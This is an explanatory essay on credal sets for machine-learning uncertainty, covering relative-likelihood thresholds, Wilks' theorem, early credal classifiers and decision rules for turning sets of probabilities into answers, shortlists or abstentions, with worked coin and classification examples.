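# Credal Sets of Plausible Models: Reporting Uncertainty and Abstaining in Deployed AI Systems

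## What a set of probabilities can say that one probability cannot

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a forecaster or computer program gives as its prediction instead of a single distribution. An ordinary weather model might put the chance of rain at 30%, while a model that predicts with credal sets might put it between 20% and 55%. The idea comes from imprecise probability, a field within philosophy and statistics. Machine learning researchers have adopted it because the width of the range can show how well the training data determine the answer. A wide range means that quite different answers remain plausible, and a system could use it to flag doubt or decline to answer.

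### Two coins

A program that must report one number for the chance of heads gives 50% both for a coin that long testing has shown to be fair and for a possibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The first 50% is based on a record of tosses, and the second only on the lack of any reason to favour heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this pair to show what a set of probabilities adds. The tested coin gets the single value 0.5, or the interval [0.5, 0.5], while the untossed coin gets every value in [0, 1].

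In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who insisted that knowing two chances are equal is different from not knowing the chances. They also concede that the difference may not matter. Someone who must call heads or tails immediately does equally well with a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is unknown. The difference matters once the person can wait, test the coin first, or abstain. Abstaining here means declining to give a single answer, whether by refusing, passing the question to a person, or saying that the answer is not known.

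If a bet has expected value e, the opposite side has expected value −e, so anyone who holds a single probability must find at least one side acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this rules out declining both sides. Someone who holds the whole interval [0, 1] can decline both, because each side has a negative expected value under some probability in the set.

### Chance and ignorance

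The two kinds of doubt are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the true probabilities are known. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model predicting a fair coin toss, where no extra context or training data will raise its accuracy above 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model of the world is right, and more information could reduce it. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" as they would be about a coin toss, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

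The line between chance and ignorance is not fixed in nature. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so some of what looked like chance was ignorance of the physics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because they have become overloaded and confusing. It argues that measures of uncertainty should instead come from the decision at hand and the losses attached to it. This objection applies most strongly to attempts to split a system's uncertainty into two numbers. The contrast between the coins requires only that someone fix which features of the toss the models may use, then ask whether the evidence picks out one of those models.

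### From data to a set of models

A learner receives examples, each an input with its correct label. It then chooses a model, which assigns a probability to every possible label for any new input. The model class is the set of models the learner could in principle choose. It might contain every bias h from 0 to 1 for a coin, or every setting of the weights for a neural network. A model class is well-specified if it contains the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise.

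The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose ten tosses produce a particular sequence with six heads. A coin that lands heads with probability h produces that sequence with probability h⁶(1 − h)⁴, which is highest at h = 0.6. The maximum-likelihood model is therefore h = 0.6, with a likelihood of about 0.00119, but a fair coin has a likelihood almost as high, about 0.00098. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) use such a sample from a fair coin. The maximum-likelihood model is wrong in this case, and its prediction of 60% doesn't show that other models fit the data almost as well. They therefore keep every model whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest, and report all the predictions those models make.

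Nobody can list every plausible setting of a neural network's weights, so practitioners usually train several models on the same task (an ensemble) and use the spread of their predictions to approximate the spread across all plausible settings.

### The shape of a prediction

When there are three possible answers, such as win, draw and loss, each probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle whose corners represent the three answers. A corner means certainty of that result, the centre gives each result a probability of one third, and a point near the "win" corner makes a win likely. This triangle is called the probability simplex. With K answers, the simplex is the corresponding figure in K − 1 dimensions.

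An ordinary prediction is a point in this triangle, and a credal set is a region of it. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) describes a credal set that is a single point as expressing aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty, even when the point is at the centre. The entire triangle represents complete ignorance. Between these extremes, the region's position reflects chance and its size reflects ignorance.

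Suppose three models in an ensemble predict the same match:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lower probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The lower probability of an answer is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The same definitions apply to combinations of answers. The lower probability of a combination is one minus the upper probability of the remaining answers, so since a win has upper probability 0.7, "no win" has lower probability 0.3.

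Most authors, including Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, require a credal set to be closed and convex. A closed set includes its own edge. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it, so the three predictions above become the corners of a filled triangle. Including these averages requires no extra computation. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that the lowest and highest probabilities always occur at the original predictions, so a program only has to check those.

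Many methods keep only the bounds on each outcome's probability and include every distribution within them. The resulting box credal set is larger than the original set. For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) lies within all three intervals in the table, but no weighted average of the three models produces it, because a draw probability of 0.1 requires putting all the weight on Model 3, which has a win probability of 0.7.

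The term "credal set" goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed the idea from the 1970s on. He held that a clear-headed person may see that the evidence supports no exact probability, so that "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. This differs from having an exact degree of belief but being unable to identify it. Levi also held that credal sets should be convex, meaning that someone torn between two distributions should keep every average of them open as a possible compromise. This requirement is more debatable, because two distributions may each treat two events as independent while their average does not, so averaging can lose a property that both share. The statistician Peter Walley developed these ideas into a full theory of statistics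 in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which popularized the field's name.

### Correct or precise

How good is a predictor that returns patches instead of dots? Löhr and colleagues judge it by two quantities. Write Q(x) for the credal set that the predictor returns for input x, and p*(x) for the true distribution over the K answers. Coverage is how often the set contains the truth:

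coverage = probability, over inputs x, that p*(x) lies in Q(x)

Efficiency is one minus the average width of the probability intervals:

efficiency = 1 − average over x of (1/K) · Σₖ [upperₖ(x) − lowerₖ(x)]

In the football table each interval has width 0.2, so the efficiency for that match is 0.8.

Coverage and efficiency are each trivial to maximise alone. A predictor that always returns the entire simplex has coverage 1, since the simplex contains the true distribution, but efficiency 0. A predictor that always returns a single point has efficiency 1, however bad the point, but will almost never match the true distribution exactly. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) describe how raising the likelihood a model needs to count as plausible, from near zero to the maximum, shrinks the set from the whole simplex to the maximum-likelihood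 prediction. One credal predictor therefore clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on both measures and strictly better on one.

Even together, the two measures can make a predictor look better than it is, because both are averages over inputs. A predictor that returns the whole simplex for nine inputs in ten and a single, badly wrong distribution for the tenth has coverage of 0.9, but its prediction for the tenth input is useless. Coverage is also hard to measure, because it refers to the true distribution and ordinary data contain only one label per input. Löhr and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled the same item, and treated the shares of their votes as the true distribution.

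### The Bayesian alternative

The main alternative to a credal set is a probability distribution over the models. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which gives each model a weight before any data arrive. It multiplies each weight by the model's likelihood and rescales the results to get the posterior. It then predicts by averaging the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman work this through for the two coins. For the untossed coin, the weight is spread evenly over all biases, and the average is ∫₀¹ h dh = 1/2. For the fair coin, all the weight is on h = 1/2, so the average is also 1/2. Averaging erases the difference between the coins, but the distributions over h still differ, since one is flat and the other is a spike. A system could report those distributions. The two coins alone therefore don't settle whether to use a set of distributions or a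 distribution over distributions.

A Bayesian has good arguments for weights. After six heads in ten tosses, a bias of 0.6 deserves more belief than a bias of 0.35, but a set that contains both does not rank them. Weights also affect how much a prediction changes with new evidence. Under the flat prior, a single head raises the probability of heads for the untossed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, while the probability for the fair coin stays at 1/2. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence resiliency, and a Bayesian can use it to distinguish the coins without giving up precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the distinction but replies that it cannot justify preferring a bet on the fair coin, since both bets have the same expected value before the next toss.

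Learning from evidence is also difficult with sets. If a set contains every possible bias of a coin, updating each one on the evidence barely narrows the set, because a coin with a fixed bias of 0.9 still has a bias of 0.9 after a thousand tails. Only the biases 0 and 1 can ever be ruled out. Narrowing the set further requires a rule for discarding models that explain the data badly, and the cut-off in that rule is as much a human choice as a prior is.

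A set of probabilities avoids the need to spread belief over models about which nobody knows anything. Even when belief is spread evenly, the result depends on which quantity it is spread over. Suppose a cube has sides between 1 and 2 metres long. An even spread over the length gives a 50% chance that the volume is below 3.4 cubic metres, while an even spread over the volume, which runs from 1 to 8 cubic metres, gives 34%. The set of all distributions avoids this problem. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds Walley's argument that a flat distribution over distributions cannot separate ignorance from a firm belief that the possibilities are evenly spread. For example, the same flat curve would describe a coin about which there is no information and a coin from a mint known to produce every bias in equal numbers.

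Choosing a prior is also a practical problem for neural networks, because few people have a considered opinion about millions of weights. The data do not necessarily make up for this lack of prior knowledge. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* cites proofs that a learner given only ordinary labels cannot predict distributions over distributions without bias unless it makes strong prior assumptions. A set requires only a line between plausible and implausible models, and *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) defends sets on that ground, as the more direct way to encode an absence of knowledge.

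However, a wide interval can reflect conflicting evidence as well as scarce evidence. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and another that it favours tails, the interval is wide even though there is plenty of evidence. The choice of formalism may also matter less in practice than the philosophy suggests. In *probly*, a software package for comparing such methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) let image classifiers abstain on their most uncertain images and scored them on the rest. A single ordinary model was hard to beat. The methods that did beat it included both sets and distributions, and how the ensemble was built seemed to matter more than which of the two it was used to produce. The images were ranked by total uncertainty, which combines chance and ignorance, so the test could do little to reward a method for separating them.

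### Both coins in one system

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a toy problem in which distinguishing ignorance from chance would be useful. Inputs come in two kinds, 0 and 1. All the training data are of kind 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. For inputs of kind 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, set at the outset by a single fair coin toss. No amount of kind-0 data reveals anything about that bit, but a single kind-1 example reveals it completely. Young uses the problem to challenge the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, since the uncertainty about kind-1 labels is pure ignorance and more of the same data would not reduce it.

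A Bayesian average gives heads a 50% probability for both kinds of input. A credal set instead contains the predictions of every model that fits the training data well. As the data grow, its range for kind 0 narrows toward 0.5. For kind 1, which is out-of-distribution (absent from the training data), the range stays at [0, 1], because a model that always predicts heads there fits the data as well as one that always predicts tails. The wide range shows that the data don't determine the prediction.

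That calculation involves two kinds of input and one hidden bit. Young also proves that, in one common way of training, the members of an ensemble come to agree on such an input while the uncertainty stays the same, so a set computed from real networks could be narrow where it should be wide. Can a set that people can actually compute show a user that a deployed system's data underdetermine its prediction?

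## Statistical theory: choosing plausible models by relative likelihood

Keeping every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one requires a cut-off for how much worse a model can fit. Statistical theory offers several ways to choose it.

Write L(h) for the likelihood of a model h, which for independent examples is the product of the probabilities it gives to each label, and ĥ for the maximum-likelihood model. The relative likelihood of h is

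γ(h) = L(h) / L(ĥ)

which lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the best score is necessary because raw likelihoods have no useful scale. Even the best-fitting coin gives a particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails a probability below 10⁻²⁹², and nothing is wrong with that coin.

The user picks a threshold α between 0 and 1. The plausible models are those that reach it, and the credal set for a new input x consists of their predictions there:

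C_α = { h : γ(h) ≥ α }

Q_α(x) = { h(x) : h in C_α }

With α = 0.5, for example, a model stays in the set if it gives the data at least half the probability that the best model does.

### Why lowering α widens the set

If two thresholds satisfy α₂ ≤ α₁, any model with γ(h) ≥ α₁ also has γ(h) ≥ α₂, so C_α₁ is a subset of C_α₂. The models in C_α₂ therefore make every prediction that the models in C_α₁ make, so Q_α₁(x) is a subset of Q_α₂(x) at every input x.

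Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* and infer that, as α decreases, the lower probability in each interval falls or stays the same, while the upper probability rises or stays the same.

This makes α a control for the trade-off between correctness and precision. Lowering α can never remove the true distribution from a set that contained it, so coverage cannot fall. It also can never narrow an interval, so efficiency cannot rise. Other ways of widening a set don't guarantee this. For example, retraining an ensemble with different settings may produce wider intervals that no longer contain the true distribution.

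### Six heads in ten tosses

After six heads in ten tosses the best-fitting bias is 0.6, and a coin with bias h has relative likelihood

γ(h) = (h / 0.6)⁶ · ((1 − h) / 0.4)⁴

For a fair coin this comes to about 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rules the fair coin out, although in the illustration that Löhr and colleagues give, a fair coin produced the tosses. Solving γ(h) = α for other thresholds gives these intervals for the probability of heads:

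| Threshold α | 6 heads in 10 | 600 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 1/32 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

With ten tosses, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.15 brings the fair coin back into the set and cuts the efficiency from 0.86 to 0.45. With 1,000 tosses, a threshold of 0.15 gives an efficiency of 0.94, and any sensible threshold excludes the fair coin because its relative likelihood has fallen to about two in a billion.

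The table reflects a simple formula. For a coin tossed n times, γ(h) = exp(−n · KL(ĥ‖h)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A bias is plausible when

KL(ĥ‖h) ≤ log(1/α) / n

so α and the amount of data together set the size of the region. A hundred times as many tosses shrink the interval to about a tenth of its width. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr and colleagues use the same formula for classifiers, with n replaced by a weighted count of the training examples that resemble the new input. Where there are few such examples, the set stays wide.

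### Wilks' theorem

Nothing so far explains why anyone would choose 0.15. The usual reason is a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. Suppose the model class contains the true model h* and has d free parameters. Then, under conditions given below, as the data grow, the distribution of

−2 log γ(h*)

approaches the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of d squared, independent, standard normal variables.

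For one parameter the reason is easy to see. Near its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola. Denœux (2022), in *Likelihood-based belief function*, a paper first published in 2014, uses this to approximate the relative likelihood by a bell curve. For a coin, the curve is

γ(h) ≈ exp(−(h − ĥ)² / 2s²), with s² = ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n

where s is the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth. Putting h = h* and taking logarithms gives −2 log γ(h*) ≈ ((ĥ − h*)/s)². That is the square of a roughly standard normal quantity, which stays below 1.96² = 3.84 in 95% of samples. The true bias therefore has a relative likelihood of at least e^(−3.84/2) ≈ 0.147 in 95% of samples, and a set with α near 0.15 is approximately a 95% confidence interval.

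By the same calculation, α = 0.9 corresponds to coverage of only 35%. A set with that threshold misses the truth about two times in three, so the miss in the coin example is unsurprising.

Ten tosses are too few for the theorem to be accurate. A fair coin has a relative likelihood above 0.15 whenever the ten tosses contain three to seven heads, which happens 89% of the time. At α = 0.9, the fair coin stays in the set only if there are exactly five heads, which happens 25% of the time. With six heads in ten tosses, the bell curve puts the upper end of the 0.15 interval at 0.90, but the exact value is 0.85. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the approximate and exact intervals agree to two decimal places.

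Besides plenty of data, the theorem requires a well-specified model class, because otherwise there is no true h* for the set to contain. The class must also be regular, which roughly means that the likelihood varies smoothly, different parameter values give different predictions, and the true parameter value is not at the edge of the permitted range. A coin with two tails violates the last condition. Every toss lands tails, so the estimate is always exactly right and −2 log γ(h*) is always 0 instead of following a chi-squared distribution. That violation is harmless, but neural networks badly violate the second condition, since very different weights can produce the same predictions.

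### The whole model and the single prediction

Suppose someone tosses ten different coins, many times each, and asks which combinations of ten biases are plausible. The relative likelihood of a combination is the product of the relative likelihoods of its ten biases. Each true bias has a relative likelihood a little under 1, so the product for all ten is much lower. By Wilks' theorem, keeping every model with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15 gives 95% coverage with one parameter, 85% with two, 57% with four and only 4% with ten. Keeping 95% coverage would require lowering the threshold to about 0.0001 for ten parameters and about 10⁻²⁷ for a hundred.

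That sounds fatal for any model with more than a handful of parameters. But a user rarely wants the whole model. The user wants the probability of one answer for one input, and a set can contain the right probability without containing the right model. A probability p for that answer belongs to the interval if at least one plausible model predicts it, so what counts is the best score among models that predict p:

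γ_x(p) = the largest γ(h) among models h that give the answer probability p at input x

Statisticians call this the relative profile likelihood. In the ten-coin example, a given bias for the first coin has the highest relative likelihood when the other nine biases are set to their best estimates, so the other nine coins do not lower it. The interval for the first coin is therefore the same as if it were the only coin, and its coverage is about 95%. Wilks' theorem extends to profile likelihoods in general, but d is now the number of only those quantities that the user asks about.

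A question with K possible answers has K − 1 free probabilities, because the last one follows from the rest. At α = 0.15, the predictions of the plausible models include the full true distribution in about 95% of samples when there are two answers, 85% when there are three and 8% when there are ten. Adding weighted averages, or replacing the set with its box, can raise these percentages. The number of model parameters doesn't affect them, provided the data are plentiful relative to that number.

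Wilks' 95% coverage is an average over training sets for one fixed input, whereas Löhr and colleagues measure average coverage over inputs for a system trained once. An unlucky training set can distort the intervals at many inputs together, so a particular deployed system's coverage may be much lower than 95% without contradicting the theorem.

### Evidence without a prior

Another argument for relative likelihood does not rely on repeated sampling. Under the likelihood principle, two experiments with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity. Suppose one person decides to toss a coin ten times and gets six heads. Another decides to stop at the fourth tail, which comes on the tenth toss. Both likelihoods are proportional to h⁶(1 − h)⁴, so γ(h) is identical. But a conventional significance test gives different results, because a fair coin would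 produce at least six heads 38% of the time under the first plan and 25% under the second.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two milder principles, sufficiency and conditionality. Sufficiency permits discarding details of the data whose distribution, given a suitable summary, doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Conditionality permits ignoring experiments that someone might have run but did not. Denœux illustrates conditionality with a measurement taken on one of two instruments picked at random. Once we know which instrument produced the reading, the other is irrelevant. Many statisticians use methods that violate the likelihood principle, although Denœux thinks very few would give up either premise.

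A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall based an approach to statistics on likelihood ratios, with thresholds that do not rely on Wilks's theorem. Edwards used a drop of two units in the log-likelihood, which gives α = e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Royall used ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks for fairly strong and strong evidence. He illustrated them by comparing an urn containing only white balls with an urn in which half the balls are white. Three white draws in a row, with replacement, favour the first urn by 2³ = 8, and five favour it by 2⁵ = 32. By Royall's benchmarks, α = 1/8 keeps every model against which the data provide less than fairly strong evidence. For the coin, this gives biases from 0.29 to 0.86, almost the same interval as before.

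If one false rival is fixed in advance, the chance that its likelihood is at least k times that of the true model is at most 1/k, for any amount of data. The bound holds because the ratio L(rival)/L(true) averages at most 1 over data from the true model, and a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can be k or more at most 1/k of the time.

Relative likelihood, however, compares each model with a rival chosen after seeing the data. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, illustrates the problem with an example from Birnbaum, simplified by David Cox and David Hinkley. A machine prints one number from 1 to 100. Under hypothesis 0, all numbers are equally likely. Under each of hypotheses 1 to 100, the machine always prints the number of that hypothesis. Whichever number is printed, the hypothesis with that number gives it a probability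 of 1, while hypothesis 0 gives it a probability of 0.01. So even when hypothesis 0 is true, its relative likelihood is always 0.01, and a set with any higher threshold always excludes it.

Birnbaum took such cases to mean that "no such adequate concept of statistical evidence can exist", adequate meaning that it satisfies the likelihood principle and also rarely misleads. Walley disagreed and proposed dividing by an average likelihood instead of the maximum:

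γ_Q(h) = L(h) / (average of L over the class, with fixed weights Q)

The short proof above applies again because the average is a rival model fixed in advance. The true model scores α or less in at most a fraction α of samples, for any sample size, any number of parameters and any choice of Q. In the machine example with equal weights, hypothesis 0 always scores 1. The weights look like a Bayesian prior, but they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. A bad choice of weights makes the set wider, but the guarantee still holds.

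This guarantee makes the sets wider. For six heads in ten tosses, with equal weights on all biases, a guaranteed 95% set runs from 0.19 to 0.92, while the ordinary set with α = 0.15 runs from 0.30 to 0.85. For the mean of a normal distribution, Walley calculates that the guaranteed 95% intervals are always at least 1.25 times as wide as the standard ones. Part of the extra width protects against stopping rules that depend on the results. A person who keeps tossing a fair coin until its relative likelihood drops below 0.15 will eventually succeed, but Walley's guarantee holds under such rules. He concedes that his general methods may seem too cautious for most practical problems. Most of the classifiers discussed here still divide by the maximum likelihood.

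### Denœux's derivation and the objections to it

Another denominator has better guarantees, but Denœux derives dividing the likelihood by its maximum within Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1 without requiring plausibilities to add up to 1. He places three requirements on pl(h), the plausibility of a model h after seeing data.

The plausibility pl(h) of a model h should depend on the data only through the likelihood L(h), as the likelihood principle requires. If a prior is available, combining it with pl should give the ordinary Bayesian posterior, so pl(h) must equal c · L(h) for some constant c. Finally, pl should be no more informative than the evidence requires, so c should be as large as possible. Since no plausibility can exceed 1, the largest possible c is 1/L(ĥ), where ĥ is the maximum-likelihood model, and pl(h) is the relative likelihood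 L(h)/L(ĥ).

A group of models then gets the plausibility of its best member. After six heads in ten tosses, "the coin favours heads" has plausibility 1, and "the coin does not favour heads" has plausibility 0.82, because the best model in that group is the fair coin. It is sensible that both values are high, since ten tosses are too few to distinguish well between the two claims.

Glenn Shafer proposed this use of likelihood without a formal justification and later rejected it. If an analyst turns two batches of data into plausibilities separately and merges them by Dempster–Shafer theory's own rule, the result generally differs from that of analysing all the data together. Denœux answers that multiplying the relative likelihoods and rescaling gives the right result, though he admits that the failure of the standard rule "remains to be convincingly explained". The objection matters more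 to Dempster–Shafer theory than to credal prediction, because a credal learner multiplies likelihoods over all its examples before applying the threshold.

The other objection concerns betting. An upper probability can serve as a price limit for bets, and anyone who uses relative likelihoods this way may accept a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens, known as a sure loss. Walley and Moral (1999), in *Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function*, propose rules for a finite number of hypotheses that avoid sure loss without a prior. When the likelihood is the same for every hypothesis, their rules correctly return complete ignorance. Denœux replies that his plausibilities are not betting prices. A similar reply works for a credal predictor, which uses γ only to decide which models to keep and takes its probabilities from the models' predictions. But then the betting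 interpretation can't justify the threshold α, so the justification has to come from Wilks' theorem, a convention like Royall's, or testing.

### Credal classifiers before deep learning

The first widely used credal classifier, Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier from around 2001, used a set of priors rather than a likelihood threshold. It extends naive Bayes, a method that treats the features of a case as independent of each other once the class is known. Naive Bayes needs a prior, and with little data the choice of prior can change the answer. Zaffalon's classifier rejects a class only if some other class is more probable under every prior in the set.

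For a coin, each prior in the set acts like a few imaginary tosses added to the data, with any proportion of heads. With two imaginary tosses, six heads in ten gives an interval from 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.50 to 0.67. After 600 heads in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.599 to 0.601, about thirty times narrower than the likelihood interval at α = 0.15. It is this narrow because its width shows only how much the choice of prior could still matter, which is very little after 1,000 tosses, and does not reflect chance variation in the tosses. If the true bias is 0.6, an interval made this way from 1,000 tosses contains it only about 5% of the time.

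Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011), in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, kept Zaffalon's independence assumption and his rule for rejecting classes, but replaced the set of priors with a likelihood threshold. If no training example of a class has some feature value of the new case, Zaffalon's classifier can never rank that class above another, however strong the remaining evidence. Plain maximum likelihood has a similar problem with these zero counts. They addressed this by including the new case in the likelihood as an example whose class is missing. When they compared the two credal classifiers at settings where both gave a single answer about equally often, the classifications were almost the same.

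A follow-up by Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, *Likelihood-Based Robust Classification with Bayesian Networks*, extended the method to networks that allow features to depend on each other. In its small demonstration, three of the eight training examples share the new case's feature value, and two of those three belong to class A, so the best estimate of the probability of class A is 2/3. But if only the labelled examples count, an even split has a relative profile likelihood of 0.84, far above the threshold of 0.15, so the classifier returns both classes. With the same proportions, it would take 24 out of 36 matching examples for the even split to fall below the threshold and the classifier to return only A.

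The experiment tested the method with α = 0.15 on seven standard datasets of 150 to 768 cases. The method gave a single class for around 90% of cases or more. An ordinary network with the same structure was significantly less accurate on the cases where the credal version returned several classes than on the rest, so the method picked out hard cases. On the three datasets with more than two classes, those multiple answers listed 58% of the classes on average and included the right one 84% of the time. Random lists of the same length would include it 58% of the time, so the improvement was not huge. The experiment also omitted an obvious comparison with an ordinary network that abstains when its top probability is low, which might have found much the same cases.

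Senge, Bösner and colleagues, in *Reliable Classification*, published in 2014, avoided choosing a threshold. For a question with two answers, they call an answer plausible to the extent that some model both fits the data well and strongly favours that answer:

π(heads) = the largest value, over all h, of min( γ(h), 2h − 1 )

with anything below zero counted as zero, and the mirror image for tails. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two plausibilities, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger. After six heads in ten this gives about 0.29 for epistemic and 0.48 for aleatoric uncertainty. After 600 in 1,000, the epistemic part is practically zero and the aleatoric part is about 0.75. The coin is still hard to predict, but no longer because its bias is unknown.

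They applied this to 1,199 patients who had gone to a general practitioner with chest pain, of whom 135 turned out to have coronary heart disease. Each patient was described by five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the pain depended on exercise. One model class was logistic regression, in which each attribute shifts the odds by its own fixed amount. The other was a table with a separate probability for each of the 32 possible combinations of attributes. Accuracy stayed at about 92% with or without the uncertainty calculation. (Declaring every patient free of heart disease would have scored 89%.)

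The doctors had also estimated each patient's probability of heart disease, so Senge and colleagues could compare the program's uncertainty with the doctors'. The rank correlation was a little over 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.43 for the table. Letting the program abstain on the patients it was most uncertain about raised its accuracy on the rest, and the same happened on eight benchmark datasets. But they ranked the cases by total uncertainty, so this experiment, like the one with *probly*, could not show whether separating ignorance from chance helps. They also did not check whether the original models' probabilities would have ranked the patients just as well.

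The measured epistemic uncertainty depended heavily on the model class. In the table, a rare combination of attributes has few patients to learn from, and uncertainty fell as the number of patients with a combination grew, with a rank correlation of −0.91. For logistic regression the correlation was only −0.15, because that class assumes that each attribute works the same way in every patient, so common combinations inform rare ones. The resulting lower uncertainty is justified if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the program is overconfident about the patients it has rarely seen. The likelihood calculation cannot reveal this error, because Senge and colleagues assume that the model class is correct.

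Their program took about 1.5 seconds per prediction because it had to search the model class again for every patient. Logistic regression on five attributes has six parameters to search over.

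## Decision theory: turning a set into an answer, a shortlist or an abstention

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an answer's expected reward equals its probability, so a program that predicts with a single distribution should give the most probable answer. The distributions in a credal set may disagree about which answer that is. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that a set ranks one option above another only if every distribution in it does. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so the program needs another rule to choose between them.

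### Four decision rules

Interval dominance uses only each answer's lower and upper probabilities. It drops an answer if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some other answer, and returns the rest as a shortlist. The rule is quick to compute, but the shortlist can include an answer that no plausible model ranks first. Suppose one plausible model gives answers A, B and C the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and another gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). The intervals for A and B overlap, so interval dominance returns both answers, although each model puts A ahead of B.

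Maximality, the rule in Zaffalon's naive credal classifier, drops an answer only if a single other answer is more probable under every distribution in the set. In this example, A is always more probable than B and C, so maximality returns only A.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an answer only if at least one distribution in the credal set makes it the most probable. Suppose two models give answers A, B and C probabilities of (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.30, 0.65). Neither A nor C beats B under both models, so maximality keeps B. But every weighted average of the two models gives B 0.30 and either A or C at least 0.35, so E-admissibility keeps only A and C.

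Including averages of the models' predictions in the set can change which answers are E-admissible. If two models give A, B and C probabilities of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.35, 0.60), neither ranks B first, but their equal average, (0.325, 0.35, 0.325), does. B is therefore E-admissible in the convex set but not in the original pair.

Γ-maximin (Γ is a traditional symbol for the set) finds each answer's worst expected reward and picks the answer for which this is highest. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, that is the answer with the highest lower probability. For the models (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.30, 0.65), it picks B, whose probability is always 0.30, because A and C could each be as low as 0.05. Yet B is not the most probable answer under any plausible distribution. Whether picking it is sensible depends on how much the user fears the worst case.

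Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that every E-admissible answer is also maximal. Every maximal answer also survives interval dominance, so interval dominance gives the longest lists and E-admissibility the shortest. With only two possible answers, the three rules agree, and both answers stay on the list if the probability interval for either one contains 0.5.

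Γ-maximin is cautious about losses, but it selects a single answer unless there is a tie. To let it abstain, a designer has to add abstention as an option with its own reward. If passing the question to a person has a reward of 0.5, the program answers only when some answer has a lower probability above 0.5.

### Three predictions

The intervals below illustrate the rules. The first two predictions have three possible answers, and the near tie has two. Each set contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within its intervals.

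| Prediction | A | B | C | Shortlist | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.30 | A | A |
| Wide overlap | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.12 | A, B | A |
| Near tie | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 | none | A, B | A or B |

In the prediction with a clear leader, A's lower probability of 0.45 is above the upper probabilities of B and C, so all four rules return A alone, even though the exact probabilities are uncertain. A is the best available answer, but it could still be wrong 55% of the time.

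In the wide overlap, C drops out because its upper probability of 0.12 is below A's lower probability of 0.30. But the set contains both (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), which favours A, and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), which favours B, so the three shortlist rules return A and B. Γ-maximin returns only A, because A's worst case of 0.30 is slightly better than B's 0.25. A user who sees only that answer can't tell how close B was.

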